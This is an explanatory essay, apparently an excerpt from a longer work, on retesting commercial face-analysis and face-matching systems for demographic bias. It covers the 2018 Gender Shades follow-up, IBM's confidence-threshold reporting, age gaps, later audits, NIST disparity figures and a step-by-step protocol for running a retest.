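A company that announces a fix usually relies on its own measurements. An outsider can check by rerunning the original test, as Buolamwini and Deborah Raji did with the *Gender Shades* portraits on August 21, 2018. By then all three companies named in the first audit had released new versions of their gender classifiers. The two researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

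### The 2018 follow-up

| | New version released after | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 | Error rate for darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 days | 34.4 points | 16.71 points | 16.97% |
| Microsoft | 189 days | 20.8 points | 1.52 points | 1.52% |
| Face++ | 190 days | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not named in 2017 | not measured | 31.37 points | 31.37% |
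| Kairos | not named in 2017 | not measured | 22.5 points | 22.5% |

The three named companies' classifiers improved most on darker-skinned women, the group they had misclassified most often. None narrowed the gap by getting worse on lighter-skinned men, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

IBM's new rate corresponds to 46 errors on 271 darker-skinned women, down from 94. These totals don't show how many women the new version got wrong for the first time. The worst case for the significance test is that it corrected all 94 old errors and made 46 new ones. Even then, McNemar's test gives (94 − 46)² / (94 + 46) = 16.5, far above the 3.84 needed for significance, so the improvement is statistically significant. But the new version still misclassified about one in six of these women.

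Microsoft's 1.52% error rate matches four errors among 263 or 264 women, but no whole number of errors among all 271. The follow-up left out portraits in which a service found no face, so Microsoft's service probably found none in seven or eight of the women's portraits. Counting those as failures would raise its error rate to about 4%.

The follow-up also combined the three darker of the six skin types, so a reader cannot tell how much the new versions helped women with the darkest type, who had fared worst. In 2017, two of the three services had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for these women, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Guessing at random would give an error rate of 50%.

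### Whether naming the companies caused the improvement

In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as those of the named companies in 2017. This fits the idea that public criticism pushed the named companies to act, but the comparison is weaker because there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. If Amazon's gap had been 50 points in 2017, for example, it would have fallen by almost as much as Microsoft's even though Amazon wasn't named.

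Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that Amazon's accuracy had not improved when the researchers retested it after a couple of months. This is only a hint that Amazon was not improving quickly, since a couple of months is short compared with the six months Microsoft and Face++ took to release their new versions.

IBM had started work on its new model before it heard of the audit. In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, chief architect of the company's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab that IBM had been working on the model for "roughly eight to nine months", so work began in May or June 2017, half a year before the researchers sent IBM their paper. The new model used a different neural network and half a million training images with a better balance of people. Puri said it was not specifically a response to the paper, but that IBM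 had checked it against Buolamwini's benchmark. The audit may have influenced how IBM tested the model and when it released it.

The companies could also have tuned their classifiers to the test. They never received the portraits, but *Gender Shades* named the six parliaments, whose websites were public. A company could have trained on those portraits, or tried several models and released the one that did best on them. Either would have lowered its error rate on this test more than on photographs of other people.

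A later result strengthens the case for naming companies. The follow-up named Amazon in January 2019, and by October, when Raji and colleagues ran their celebrity test, Amazon's gender gap had almost vanished. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a large gap. But some of Amazon's improvement could be due to the different photographs used in the celebrity test, and without an earlier measurement for Clarifai, we can't tell whether its gap had changed. Naming companies probably made them fix the problem sooner, but we don't know how much they would have improved anyway.

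A tester could get a clearer answer by measuring several companies' products at the start and naming only some of the companies in the first report. But customers of the unnamed companies would keep using products that the tester knows are faulty. Delaying the remaining names by a few months might be defensible, but delaying them by years would not be.

### IBM's two error rates

When IBM released its new version, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. In the follow-up, the auditors found a rate of 16.97%. IBM had run its own copy of the test and counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. The auditors counted every answer, taking whichever of the two labels scored higher.

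Invented counts show how much this choice can matter:

| | Darker women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 271 | 385 |
| Score above 99%, right | 140 | 380 |
| Score above 99%, wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Score of 99% or less, right | 85 | 4 |
| Score of 99% or less, wrong | 41 | 1 |
| Error rate, all answers | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Error rate, scores above 99% only | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Share of people left out | 46.5% | 1.3% |

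Most of the wrong answers have low scores, so leaving out low-scoring answers removes 41 of the 46 errors on women. The error gap shrinks from 16.7 points to 3.4, although the model is the same. Nearly half of the women now get no answer, compared with about one man in 77.

A customer whose app discards every answer scored at 99% or less would see the lower rate, while a customer who uses all the answers would see the higher one. It would have been fair for IBM to publish its figure if it had also stated what share of each group it left out.

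IBM also said its error rate for facial analysis had fallen nearly ten-fold, according to Biometric Update's *IBM plans massive data set to improve facial recognition*. Dividing the 2017 rate of 34.7% by 3.46% gives about ten, so IBM probably compared an old rate for all answers with a new rate for confident ones. When every answer was counted both times, the rate had only halved. The threshold may not explain the whole difference between IBM's results and the auditors', because IBM did not use exactly the same photographs.

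### Tasks that nobody had audited

Companies sell gender classification alongside other predictions made from the same face. Raji and colleagues tested five of these tasks on their 1,600 celebrity photographs. The table gives the percentage-point difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among four groups.

| | Gender | Age | Smile | Naming the celebrity | Finding the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
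| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 8.02 | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 9.75 | 6.71 | 0.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 3.00 | 10.50 | 0.50 |

With 400 photographs in each group, Microsoft's gender gap amounts to one photograph and Amazon's to two. Their age gaps are much larger, and both services did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested.

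The table is only weak evidence for this, though it is plausible. Nobody had measured the age gaps before the first audit, so they may once have been even larger. Age is also harder to classify than gender. Microsoft got 99.94% of genders right, which leaves no room for a large gap, but only 74% of ages. Clarifai had not been audited on either task, and its age gap was less than half the size of the other two.

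The age gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, even though each group had only 20 people. If errors on photographs of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 photographs provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is then about 22 points, which is smaller than either gap. A product can therefore have almost no gap on one task and a very large one on another, so fixing its gender labels is not evidence that its age estimates have improved.

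### Later audits and other photographs

*Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) retested Amazon's and Microsoft's services on the same celebrity photographs. Accuracy on gender had hardly changed. Microsoft's fell by 0.63 points, or ten photographs, the same number in which its service found no face. Accuracy on smiles rose by 12.9 points for Microsoft and fell by 5.5 for Amazon, while accuracy on age fell by 21.2 points for Microsoft and 17.5 for Amazon.

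The two audits may have scored age differently, so those last two figures may not mean that the services became much worse at estimating it. Jaiswal and colleagues accepted a guess within four years of the true age in either direction. *Saving Face* allowed "an 8-year acceptance margin", which could mean eight years in either direction. If it did, and Microsoft's errors followed a bell curve, halving the margin from eight years to four would cut its accuracy from 74% to about 43% without any change in the software. The actual fall was smaller, to about 53%.

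Jaiswal and colleagues also say that bias in age prediction had increased. Their results do not support this for Microsoft and Amazon, whose age gaps on these photographs were 16 and 19 points, down from 29. The smaller gaps do not necessarily mean that the services improved, because a gap can also shrink when a service gets worse for everyone.

Their most useful contribution was testing the services on two more sets of photographs. One was the Chicago Face Database, the collection of studio portraits that a Twitter user had tried on the cropping program. The other was a sample of 7,000 faces, 500 from each of 14 groups, from FairFace, a collection taken from Flickr. The table compares the gender gaps on these two sets with the earlier gaps on parliamentary portraits.

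| Gender gap (points) | Parliaments, 2018 | Celebrities | Chicago portraits | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.2 |
| Amazon | 31.4 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| Face++ | 3.6 | 2.5 | 21.3 | 15.8 |

In 2018 Microsoft and Face++ seemed to have fixed similar problems about equally well. On the Chicago studio portraits, Microsoft's gap was still only one point, while Face++ did far worse on Black women than on several groups of men. Microsoft's improvement evidently carried over to portraits of other people. Face++ may have tuned its classifier to the parliamentary portraits or later released a worse version, or the classifier may have had trouble with something particular to the Chicago portraits, such as their blank expressions. Retesting only on the parliamentary portraits would have missed the problem.

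Microsoft's 20-point gap on FairFace, by contrast, must come mostly from missed faces. Its service found a face in 5,717 of the 7,000 pictures, or 82%, and Jaiswal and colleagues counted the rest as wrong. The service labelled gender correctly in about 80% of all the pictures, so it was right about roughly 98% of the faces it found. The gap would largely disappear under the rule in *Gender Shades*, which left out undetected faces. A customer whose app cannot find a Black man's face still has a problem, but retraining the gender classifier would not solve it.

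Picture quality also affected the results. When Jaiswal and colleagues added coloured grain to the celebrity photographs to imitate a photo app's filter, Microsoft's gender gap rose from 1 point to 36, and Amazon's service found a face in only 20 of the 1,600 pictures. The photographs were only 128 pixels square, so the effect would probably be weaker on a modern phone picture.

### Face matching in 2026

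The most thorough repeat testing is of face matching, a different task from labelling an image. NIST tests the software companies submit on photographs it does not share with them, and measures new versions the same way as old ones. For its one-to-one tests, it sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains. It then compares demographic groups at that threshold.

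By September 2026 the ranking of the best face recognition algorithms had changed, but demographic disparities persisted, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. That June, NIST's Patrick Grother gave the example of a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics. It falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons and Nigerian women over 65 once in 72 (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). The second rate is about 220 times the first, a difference the overall average would not show.

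Differences between groups can be equally large in searches of a large collection. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, gives the example of an algorithm whose false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for European women, and 19 times as common for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. A buyer can therefore avoid a 200-fold difference by choosing better software.

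Part of the difference comes from the collection being searched, which held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 11,000 West African women. If false matches mostly occur within a group, an East Asian woman had 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as an East European woman. Adjusting for this lowers the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60, but raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50. An operator who changes the collection and the software at the same time cannot tell which change affected the number of false alarms.

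NIST also distinguishes two kinds of error that need different repairs. Poor lighting or a badly placed camera can make software miss true matches more often in one group, and better photography can help. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, often because the training data had too few people from some groups. A police force that buys better cameras should therefore test for both errors afterwards, and should not expect the cameras to remove the difference in false matches.

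### How to run a retest

A tester should plan the retest before reporting the first result, because some of the steps are impossible later.

1. **Keep photographs that the company has never seen.** Uploading a picture to an API gives the company a copy. The tester can split the collection of people at random, upload one half for the first test and keep the other. Suppose the first half gives an error rate of 30%. After the fix, the rate is 5% on the same photographs but 15% on the unseen half. The company has improved its classifier, but it has probably also tuned it to the pictures it received.
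2. **Record the version, the date and every setting.** Amazon objected that the follow-up had not tested its latest version. If the company still offers the old version, run both on the same day, so that nothing except the software differs between them.
3. **Fix the counting rules.** Decide in advance what to do with undetected faces, refusals and low scores, and how close an age estimate must be. Choose the main fairness measure too. If the first test used a poor rule, use it again for comparison and report the better one beside it.
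4. **Fix the threshold, and check what it now means.** Scores from two versions of a product may not be comparable, and NIST warns that face-matching thresholds often depend on the version. Test at the old setting, which many customers will leave unchanged. Then test at a setting that gives the same rate of missed cases as before.
5. **Add a second set of photographs from another source.** It should differ in lighting, pose and picture quality. Run part of it during the first test as well, or there will be no earlier result to compare it with.
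6. **Test related labels and tasks.** If "gun" has disappeared from pictures of dark-skinned hands, look for "firearm" and "weapon". If a company has repaired gender, test age and face detection. Look inside broad groups too, such as women with the darkest skin.
7. **Count new errors separately from old ones.** A version that corrects 60 people and fails 12 others is not the same as one that corrects 48 and fails nobody, though both have 48 fewer errors.
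8. **Repeat the test on a schedule.** Test every announced version, and at least twice a year if the company changes its model without notice.

The fourth step can expose a fix that only has the effect of moving the threshold. The invented content filter from earlier flagged 2% of group A's harmless pictures and 12.5% of group B's, and missed about 11% of explicit ones. Suppose a new version gives every picture a lower score. At the old threshold, it flags 0.5% and 4%, so the gap falls from 10.5 points to 3.5, but it now misses 30% of explicit pictures. The company can then lower the threshold until the filter again misses about 11%. If the old gap returns, the new version is no better than the old one at telling group B's harmless pictures from explicit ones.

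### When a retest finds nothing

If a new version made no mistakes on the 271 darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper bound on its error rate at about 1.1%. A retest of this size can confirm that a rate of 35% has fallen a long way, but it would very likely miss an insulting label that appears once in 20,000 photographs.

Finding no significant gap is also different from showing that the gap has closed, since a small test will miss most gaps. The tester should instead decide how small a gap would be acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. With n people in each of two groups and a true error rate of 5% in both, the margin of error for the gap is

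1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / n)

Reducing the margin to two points takes about 910 people in each group, and that assumes the test finds no gap. With 50 people in each group, the margin is 8.5 points, so a classifier could still have a substantial bias even if the company reports "no significant difference".
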